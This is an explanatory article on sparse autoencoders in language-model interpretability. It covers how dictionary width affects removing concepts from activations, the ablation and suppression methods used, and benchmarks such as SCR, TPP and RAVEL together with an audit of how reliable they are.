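# Dictionary size and concept removal in sparse autoencoders

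## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and what it means to remove a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image classifier. At each layer, the larger network holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token of text or patch of an image. The SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Ideally, a single entry matches a concept that people can name, such as "dog" or "written in French", and deleting that entry stops the network from using the concept. The people who train an SAE choose the length of its dictionary, and public dictionaries for the same layer of the same model differ in length by a factor of 64.

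### Why one neuron answers to several concepts

The simplest way to delete a concept, switching off the neuron that responds to it, rarely works because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that the study examines, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off to remove Korean would also damage the model's handling of citations.

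The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that the network uses to represent some property of the input. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more than n features if their directions overlap slightly.

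Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

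Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active as well. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest case, in which two on/off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is right whenever at most one of them is on. When both are on, h is zero and the decoder finds neither. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the decoder fails with probability p², so rare features can share a number with few errors. At p = 0.01, it fails on one input in ten thousand.

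It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they look. Shi and colleagues point out that storing two features on two neurons and rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

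Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks they had trained with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible. They explain this with a toy case in which a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four mutually exclusive features calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. An SAE can only separate features that the network represents differently, so no dictionary of any size could separate A from B in this case, because the activation is identical for both.

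### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a much longer vector f(x) of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns that long vector back into an approximation of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the M entries of f(x) is a latent. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction of latent i, and the latent fires more strongly the better the activation lines up with that direction. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the latent's decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum, x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which only a few weights are nonzero. The function σ determines which ones.

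Earlier papers used "feature" both for these learned units and for the directions that the network uses. To keep the two apart, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned units "latents" in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The separate word is useful because a latent may match a feature, cover part of one, or blend several.

Training uses no labels. In the standard version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out as the baseline for later designs, the SAE adjusts its weights to minimise

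$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, weighted by λ. Without the second term, an SAE with two latents per dimension, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, could copy the activation exactly without explaining anything. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable in principle. It is generally impossible to recover a long vector from a short one, but it often becomes possible if most entries of the long vector are zero. Neither term refers to concepts such as dogs or French, or to deleting them, so if a latent matches a concept, that is a by-product of describing activations accurately and sparsely.

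The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative values with zero. The penalty pushes most latent values below zero, so ReLU removes them, but it also shrinks the values that stay positive. Suppose a latent writes along a unit direction that no other latent shares, and the true amount of its feature is a. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so the latent underestimates the feature by λ/2.

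*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) avoided this shrinkage with the TopK function, which keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. The loss therefore needs no penalty, only reconstruction error. But every input gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. The JumpReLU function, which Lieberum and colleagues used, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. The penalty then counts the active latents instead of adding up their sizes, and the count can vary from token to token.

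### Width, expansion factor, L0 and dead latents

The width of an SAE, also called its dictionary size, is the number of latents, M. The expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of the activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, has 26 layers, each with 2,304-dimensional activations (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*). For layer 12, Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs of seven widths, trained on the residual stream. This is the running vector that each layer adds its output to and all later layers read from.

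| Width (latents) | Expansion factor | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7 | 4 billion |
| 32,768 | 14 | 8 billion |
| 65,536 | 28 | 8 billion |
| 131,072 | 57 | 8 billion |
| 262,144 | 114 | 8 billion |
| 524,288 | 228 | 8 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 455 | 16 billion |

As the last column shows, the widest SAE was trained on four times as much data as the narrowest, so comparisons between them need some care. Newer releases include SAEs of similar widths. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba.

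L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. It is set separately from width, and Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different L0 at each width. An L0 of 100 means that 0.6 per cent of the latents are active in the narrowest SAE in the table and about 0.01 per cent in the widest. Researchers have mostly used an L0 between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier studies had found the most interpretable latents. A fair comparison of two widths needs roughly equal L0, since a change in L0 alone can alter the results.

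A dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents in their SAEs died. They also cite an Anthropic SAE from 2024 in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. It helps to check how many of the extra latents were alive before concluding that a wider dictionary brought no benefit.

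A sparse autoencoder's width does not measure how many features the network has. The trainer picks the width in advance, and several latents may overlap in what they represent. Lieberum and colleagues expected many of the more than 30 million latents in their collection to overlap.

Widening an SAE fairly reliably improves its reconstruction. Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added latents, towards a floor that is above zero in their fitted formula. There are exceptions. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of Qwen3's attention layers with reconstructions, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less steadily than those with 16,000, at the same L0. He and colleagues suspect that the wider SAE had broken stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this.

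### Detecting, steering and removing

Detecting a concept means telling from the latents whether it is present. One common test, sparse probing, picks the latent whose average value differs most between inputs with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy means that the latent tracks the concept. The same information may also be in other latents or in a part of the activation that the SAE does not capture, and the network may not use the chosen latent's direction at all.

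Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a direction to the activation or clamping a latent to a chosen value. He et al. looked for latents that fire when Qwen3 refuses a harmful request, and used them to steer the model towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests. Their aim was to produce a behaviour, and a few strong latents can be enough for that.

Removing a concept means taking out what the activation already contains of it. The basic method with an SAE is zero ablation, which sets the chosen latents to zero before decoding. Karvonen and colleagues regard zero ablation as a stricter test than steering, because steering a few key latents can change what a model does even when many latents share the concept. Suppose three latents each contribute one unit of "dog" along the same direction. Steering by clamping one of them to −2 brings the total to zero, but setting that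 same latent to zero leaves two units in place. A successful steering experiment is therefore poor evidence that anyone has located the whole concept, since steering can cancel out latents that nobody has found.

Removing a concept well requires both completeness and isolation. Completeness is how much of the concept disappears when the chosen latents are removed, and isolation is how little else changes. Either is easy to achieve alone. Setting every latent to zero removes the concept but also everything else, and setting none to zero preserves everything, including the concept. Achieving both with a small set of latents is harder. Researchers have built tests that score the two properties.

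### A dog in a park

Take an activation that contains 3 units of "dog", 2 units of "park" and a little of something else. To keep the sums short, give it only three dimensions, with "dog" along the first, "park" along the second and the remainder along the third:

$$x = 3\,d_{\text{dog}} + 2\,d_{\text{park}} + e = (3,\ 2,\ 0.5)$$

Suppose the SAE has one latent for "dog", one for "park" and none for the remainder e, and that its biases are zero. A perfect encoder gives the dog latent the value 3 and the park latent the value 2. The decoder returns (3, 2, 0), so the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.5). Setting the dog latent to zero and decoding again gives (0, 2, 0), which removes the dog component completely and leaves the park component unchanged.

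The network also needs the 0.5 that the SAE never reconstructed. If (0, 2, 0) goes back into the network, that part is lost, even though it had nothing to do with dogs. The remedy is to compute the reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{edited}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x - f_{\text{dog}}\,d_{\text{dog}}$$

The right-hand side subtracts the dog latent's contribution from the original activation and changes nothing else. Here the result is (0, 2, 0.5), which is the ideal removal.

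A less accurate SAE can leave part of a concept in its reconstruction error. In the ReLU version with λ = 0.4, each active latent falls short by 0.2. The dog latent is then 2.8 and the park latent is 1.8, and the reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), which includes the 0.2 missing from the dog latent.

| | Edited reconstruction only | With the error added back |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0.5) |
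| Encoder that falls short by 0.2 | (0, 1.8, 0) | (0.2, 2, 0.5) |

Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error removes the dog completely, but it also weakens the park and loses the remainder. Adding the error back restores the park and the remainder, along with 0.2 units of dog. Anyone removing a concept with an SAE has to decide whether to keep the error, and if part of the concept lies there, they must choose between removing all of the concept and leaving everything else unchanged.

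In a real network, this leftover error matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on a common measure of fidelity, but that measure sets zero at the loss with the whole activation deleted, which is a very low bar. Because of this error, researchers who trace how latents affect one another often include it as an extra item in their diagrams. Shi and colleagues describe one such study, in which removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

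The example is also simplified because real feature directions overlap under superposition. If "dog" and "park" had a cosine similarity of 0.1, the 2 units of park that remain after dog is perfectly removed would still produce a reading of 0.2 along the dog direction. A crude detector could mistake this for a weak dog feature.

Above all, the example assumes that the dictionary has exactly one latent for "dog", that this latent fires on every dog, and that it adds nothing else to the reconstruction. Dictionary size affects whether each assumption holds. A dictionary that is too small may have to combine dogs and parks in one latent. A larger one has room to separate them, and because it reconstructs more of the activation, less information about the dog can remain in the reconstruction error. But it also has room for separate latents for puppies, greyhounds and guide dogs, which is known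 as feature splitting. Deleting one of these latents leaves the others in place.

Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both mention a limiting case in which extra width defeats the purpose of an SAE. With unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. The latent for (3, 2, 0.5) would then combine the dog, the park and the remainder. Deleting it would delete all three but leave the dogs in other activations, because other latents would represent them. The dictionaries people actually train lie between that extreme and one too small to distinguish a dog from a park, so the practical question is whether adding latents makes the removal of a single concept cleaner.

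## How a concept is removed and how the removal is scored

To compare a narrow dictionary with a wide one, researchers need a fixed procedure for deleting a concept and a score for how well the deletion worked. In the example of the dog in the park, it was clear which latent to delete, but a real SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Researchers have to use examples to find the relevant ones, then decide how many to suppress and how to suppress them. All three choices affect the score, so a difference between two SAEs can come from the procedure as well as from the dictionaries.

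### From labelled examples to an edited activation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, worked out an automatic version of the procedure, which later became part of SAEBench. It has six steps:

1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, such as biographies of nurses and biographies of people in other professions.
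2. Run them through the language model, encode the activations at one layer, and record how strongly each latent fires on each group.
3. Rank the latents by how closely they match the concept, and take the top k.
4. On new texts, suppress those k latents.
5. Decode, and add the SAE's reconstruction error back.
6. Put the edited activation back into the model, or pass it to a classifier that looks for the concept.

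The texts come from Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with profession and gender, and from Amazon reviews labelled with product category and rating.

The simplest way to rank latents is by the difference in their average value between the two groups, which is also how sparse probing picks them. But a large difference only shows that a latent fires on the concept, whereas deleting the latent removes what its decoder direction writes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the match between the decoder direction and a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to detect the concept from activations:

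$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

d_a is the decoder direction of latent a, P is the weight vector of the probe for concept c, and the bracket on the right is the difference in average value. The product is called the latent's attribution score. Suppose one latent averages 4 units higher on nurse biographies, but its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the probe, so it scores 0.4. Another latent averages 1 unit higher but has a dot product of 0.9, so it scores 0.9. Ranking by activation alone would put the first latent on top, although deleting it would change the probe's output less.

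The formula gives the exact average effect when the probe reads the SAE's output directly, because that output is a weighted sum of decoder directions. If the probe is at a later layer, the effect has to be approximated with gradients.

A latent can have a high attribution score even if a person would not recognise the concept in it. In 2024 the group checked for this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, look at the texts that activated each latent and discard latents unrelated to the concept. The final scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 in one test and 0.88 in the other. SAEBench omits the filter, which makes the tests faster and cheaper.

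There is no principled way to choose k. In the 2024 tests, Karvonen and colleagues raised k until SAEs differed significantly from one another, and they found that larger models needed a higher k. Choosing k this way makes the test better at separating SAEs, but it does not show how many latents the concept occupies. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested values of k from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, which is few enough latents for a person to inspect by hand.

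### Zeroing, clamping and partial suppression

If p is the concept's direction, a latent with value f and decoder direction d contributes f(d·p) along p. Zero-ablating the chosen latents can remove at most the sum of their contributions.

Clamping a latent to a negative value has no such limit. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used this method in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, an early attempt to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. Whenever a chosen latent fires, its value is replaced with −m, where m is a large number such as 100. When the latent doesn't fire, the activation stays the same, so unrelated text is mostly unaffected. When it does fire, the edit removes (f + m)(d·p) along the concept direction. Clamping can therefore cancel all of a concept through a latent that barely represents it. For example, if a latent has a value of 2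 and a dot product of only 0.05 with the concept, zeroing it removes 0.1 units of the concept, while clamping it to −100 removes 5.1.

This is why zero ablation is the stricter test, but it can still fail for reasons other than a poor dictionary. For example, the concept may be spread cleanly over thirty latents when k is 20. Clamping latents to negative values also gives the model unusual activations, since ReLU and JumpReLU encoders never produce negative latents.

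Both methods treat every nonzero value of a latent alike. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that this is too crude, because a latent may fire for several concepts but at different strengths. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), first estimates how often each value of a latent occurs under each concept in a labelled set. Given a value a, it then computes the probability that the input belongs to the target concept c, assuming that all the concepts are equally common:

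$$\pi_c(a) = \frac{p(a \mid c)}{\sum_m p(a \mid c_m)}$$

The new value is

$$\tilde{a} = \begin{cases} (1 - \pi_c(a))\,a & \text{if } |a - \mu_c| \le 2.5\,\sigma_c \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where μ_c and σ_c are the latent's mean and standard deviation on texts with the target concept.

In an invented example, the target is "sport" and the other news topics are business, science and world affairs. A latent has the value 4, and the densities at that value are 0.30 for sport and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 for the others. The probability of sport is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, so APP reduces the latent from 4 to 1. If all four densities were equal, the probability would be 0.25 and the latent would keep three quarters of its value.

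The cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations avoids relying on density estimates where there is little data, but it also leaves unusually strong activations unchanged, and these may be the clearest cases of the concept. The result also depends on which alternatives are in the labelled set. A latent that responds to both sport and gambling would look specific to sport if none of the other topics included gambling.

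Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with full masking, their name for zero ablation, and with AURA, an older method that scales each latent down by a fixed factor that depends on how well that latent distinguishes the target concept. They measured the accuracy gap, which is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. Each cell gives the accuracy gap (higher is better), followed by the rise in perplexity (lower is better).

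| Method | News topics | Emotions | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.601 / 0.230 | 0.231 / 0.075 | 0.302 / 0.342 |
| AURA | 0.577 / 0.592 | 0.336 / 0.286 | 0.406 / 0.360 |
| Full masking | 0.602 / 4.763 | 0.120 / 5.462 | 0 / 1.712 |

APP had the smallest rise in perplexity in all 25 comparisons, covering five datasets, four SAEs and the model's own neurons. AURA had the largest accuracy gap more often than APP did. Full masking matched APP's accuracy gap on news topics, but it lowered the model's confidence almost equally on all topics. The gap in confidence between the target topic and the others was 0.006, compared with 0.442 for APP.

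This comparison may make zero ablation look worse than it needs to be. Fereidouni and colleagues masked latents that were highly active on the target, whereas the attribution formula also subtracts a latent's activity on other texts. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, around 18 per cent of the 80 most active latents for each part of speech were common to all four, so zeroing those latents damages all four at once. APP's formula also applies to every latent in the layer, so the two methods differ in which latents they change as well as in how much they suppress them. The comparison is good evidence that partial suppression does less harm to the model, but it does not show how well zero ablation works when the latents are chosen more carefully.

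### Spurious Correlation Removal

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether deleting one concept makes a classifier better at detecting another. It automates SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those unrelated to its task.

The test starts by training a biased probe. For the pair "professor" and "nurse", the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the probe can use profession, gender or a mixture of both. The test set contains all four combinations. Profession and gender imply the same answer for a male professor but opposite answers for a female professor, so the probe gets one of her two labels right and the other wrong. Its accuracy, averaged over profession and gender, therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent.

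The next step is to find the k latents with the largest attribution scores, positive or negative, for a separate probe trained on gender. After zeroing them, the biased probe labels the test set again, and the score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on profession before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. A score of 1 means the deletion closed the whole gap between A_base and A_oracle. A score of 0 means it left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

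Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of deletion in 2024 on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Before deletion, the biased probe's accuracy was 72 per cent for profession and 77 per cent for gender. With the best SAE they tried, deleting gender latents raised profession accuracy to 91 per cent and lowered gender accuracy to 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

On Gemma 2 2B the probe relied mostly on profession, so the profession latents were deleted instead of the gender latents. Accuracy on gender rose from 64 to 83 per cent, but accuracy on profession fell only from 86 to 65 per cent, so much of the profession concept remained. The deletion removed more of it for architects and journalists, where accuracy on profession fell from 80 to 55 per cent.

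Weakening gender until profession outweighs it in the probe is enough to score well on SCR, so the score does not directly measure how much of the unwanted concept is left. The score also depends on how the probe was trained. On Gemma 2 2B, a large batch size produced a probe that hardly used gender, which left little bias to remove.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs pairs of concepts that can be made to correlate, and few datasets offer them. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) works with any text collection sorted into classes. It involves training one probe per class, such as accountant, architect and attorney, and finding the k latents with the highest attribution scores for each. After zeroing the latents for one class, every probe runs again. The score is the average drop in accuracy of the targeted probes minus the average drop of the others:

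$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \ne j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

A_j is the accuracy of the probe for class j before any deletion, and A_{i,j} is its accuracy after deleting the latents for class i. (The published formula has the subtractions the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the published scores are positive.)

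The following accuracies are invented.

| | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Accountant latents deleted | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Architect latents deleted | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Attorney latents deleted | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The targeted probes' accuracy drops by 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, an average of 0.20. The six other drops are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, an average of 0.02. The TPP score is therefore 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. If half of the test texts belong to the target class, a probe would be right half the time once all information about the class was removed. A complete deletion with no side effects would then score 0.42, so the invented SAE scores less than half of that.

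A TPP score can be low because deleting the latents had almost no effect on any probe, which is a failure of completeness, or because it damaged all the probes equally, which is a failure of isolation. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the two averages from which the score is computed.

A high TPP score does not prove that the concept is gone, because the same probe helps to choose the latents and to score their deletion. TPP does not train a new probe on the edited activations, and such a probe might detect the concept in latents that the original one did not use.

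SCR and TPP both apply a linear probe to the edited activation without passing that activation back into the language model, so the tests take only minutes per SAE once the activations are stored. They measure whether the probe can still detect the concept at one layer, but not whether the edit would change the model's output.

### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL, a test by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), puts the edited activation back into the model. It measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing the others. In SAEBench's version, the aim might be to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. An algorithm learns from 7,000 examples which latents to copy from the activation for "Tokyo" into the one for "Paris". The autoencoder decodes the edited latents, and the model uses the resulting activation to complete sentences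 about Paris. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

On RAVEL, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents has a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average to a disentanglement score of 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that also learned its own directions. They leave out the reconstruction error in this evaluation because adding it back often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02.

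RAVEL replaces a value instead of deleting it. As with steering, a good score is therefore evidence that a fact can be controlled, but weaker evidence that it can be removed.

The unlearning score measures whether a model loses knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. It follows the clamping method of Farrell et al. The text to forget is a collection on dangerous biology, and the text to retain comes from Wikipedia. The procedure discards any latent that fires on more than a set share of the retained text, either 0.1 or 1 per cent. Of the remaining latents, it clamps the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology text to −25, −50, −100 or −200 whenever they fire. These settings give 16 combinations.

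The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, along with questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing. The test includes only questions that the model originally got right in every ordering of the answers, so accuracy starts at 100 per cent. The score comes from the combination with the lowest accuracy on biology among those that keep accuracy on the other subjects above 99 per cent. This strictly limits side effects, at least for the four subjects tested. But since the clamps can reach −200, a wrong answer does not show that the model has lost the knowledge.

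This score depends heavily on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B scored close to zero at every width.

### An audit of the scores

Early results suggested that an SAE could score well on TPP for the wrong reasons. In the 2024 tests, an untrained SAE scored fairly well when Claude did not filter the latents. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to its roughly 9,000 active latents per input. In SAEBench, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against concluding much from this, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy.

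Chanin (May 2026), a co-author of SAEBench, tested the scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by recomputing them on the same SAE, following them through training, and applying them to artificial data with known features.

Chanin ran every test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation between runs is noise in the test. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise at the 95 per cent level.

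| Score | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, k = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, k = 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, k = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, k = 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

At k = 50, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is almost as large as the score itself, so if one SAE scores 0.15 on a single run and another scores 0.09, the first may not be better. At k = 10, the mean score was only 0.025, with a coefficient of variation of 39 per cent. A score of 0.025 means that deleting ten latents lowered the targeted probe's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points more than it lowered the other probes' accuracy.

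RAVEL's disentanglement score varies far less from run to run than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those two scores each have a standard deviation close to 0.02, while the standard deviation of their average is 0.001, so they must move in opposite directions. The balance between changing the intended fact and preserving the others seems to differ with each run.

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each for 1.5 billion tokens, and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved steadily, but SCR and TPP at k = 500 both fell. TPP declined in all four SAEs for every k of 50 or more, and SCR declined in two of them even at k = 10. The 2024 tests seem to show the opposite, since both scores rose on average with up to 50 latents deleted, but the two results could both hold if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. The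 2024 SAEs trained for only 200 million tokens and made most of their gains in the first 20 million, whereas Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million.

A removal score could correctly fall with longer training, which might improve reconstruction while spreading each concept over more latents. The decline therefore does not quite prove that the scores are faulty, though Chanin takes it as proof because more training should produce a better SAE. Settling the matter requires knowing the true features, which no one knows for a real language model.

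SynthSAEBench-16k, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), generates artificial activations as sparse sums of 16,384 known feature directions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for only a quarter of the features. He compared each SAE's removal scores with how closely its decoder directions matched the true ones, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.

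| Score | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the SAE has room for | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features it has no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR tracks quality reasonably well at k = 10, but at k = 500 the better SAEs tend to score worse. TPP shows no relation to quality at k = 10. Its correlation with quality improves at larger k, but it is even stronger when the test uses rare features that the SAE has no room to represent, which should produce no correlation. When quality is measured by whether latents fire at the right times, TPP's correlation for features within the SAE's capacity is negative at all three values of k.

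Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with one latent for each of the first 4,096 features. At k = 10, it had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the unwanted concept in these tests consists of only one or two features. The perfect SAE would then need only one or two deletions to remove the concept, and the other eight or nine would damage something else. A worse SAE that scatters the concept over ten latents would use all ten deletions to remove it. If so, a fixed k penalises the dictionaries that isolate a concept best, and a larger k penalises them more.

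The results on artificial data are also limited. Each round of SCR tests used only 9 to 12 pairs of concepts. When Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with quality at k = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but each correlation was calculated from only five trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, and against using RAVEL's cause and isolation scores separately. Chanin keeps reconstruction error, sparse probing, automated ratings of how well a description predicts when a latent fires, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The most reliable score was sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, though even with this version it was difficult to distinguish SAEs of the same design.

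Most of the surviving scores are poor measures of removal. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, at 0.857 against 0.858. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290, as they should when deleting or copying a latent no longer affects the right concept.

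RAVEL is therefore the only remaining score that involves an intervention, and it has not been checked against known features, because it needs a real language model that can answer questions. The audit left out unlearning, which requires a model trained for chat. No score based on zero ablation, the strictest test of a removal, has passed all of Chanin's checks. SCR and TPP results are still the main evidence on how dictionary size affects removal, but a difference between two widths is more trustworthy when it is larger than the noise and has the same sign at several values of k.

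## Too few latents: concepts that are missing or merged

Every removal procedure starts by choosing latents, so it depends on the dictionary having suitable ones. A narrow dictionary may have no latent for a concept, which mostly happens with rare concepts. It may also combine the concept with another concept in a single latent, mostly when the two tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

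### Rare concepts and the frequency rule

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in the widest SAE.

The researchers tested which concepts have a latent, using 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They gave the model a prompt containing each name and picked the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what those latents respond to, and a human rater judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The researchers then counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

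Common names almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories, and was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, the limit in the table's last column.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
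| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

If this pattern extends to rarer concepts, then as a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The training data would also have to grow if an SAE needs a certain number of examples to learn a concept. The widest Gemma Scope SAE in the earlier table was trained on 16 billion tokens, in which such a concept would have appeared only about 16 times.

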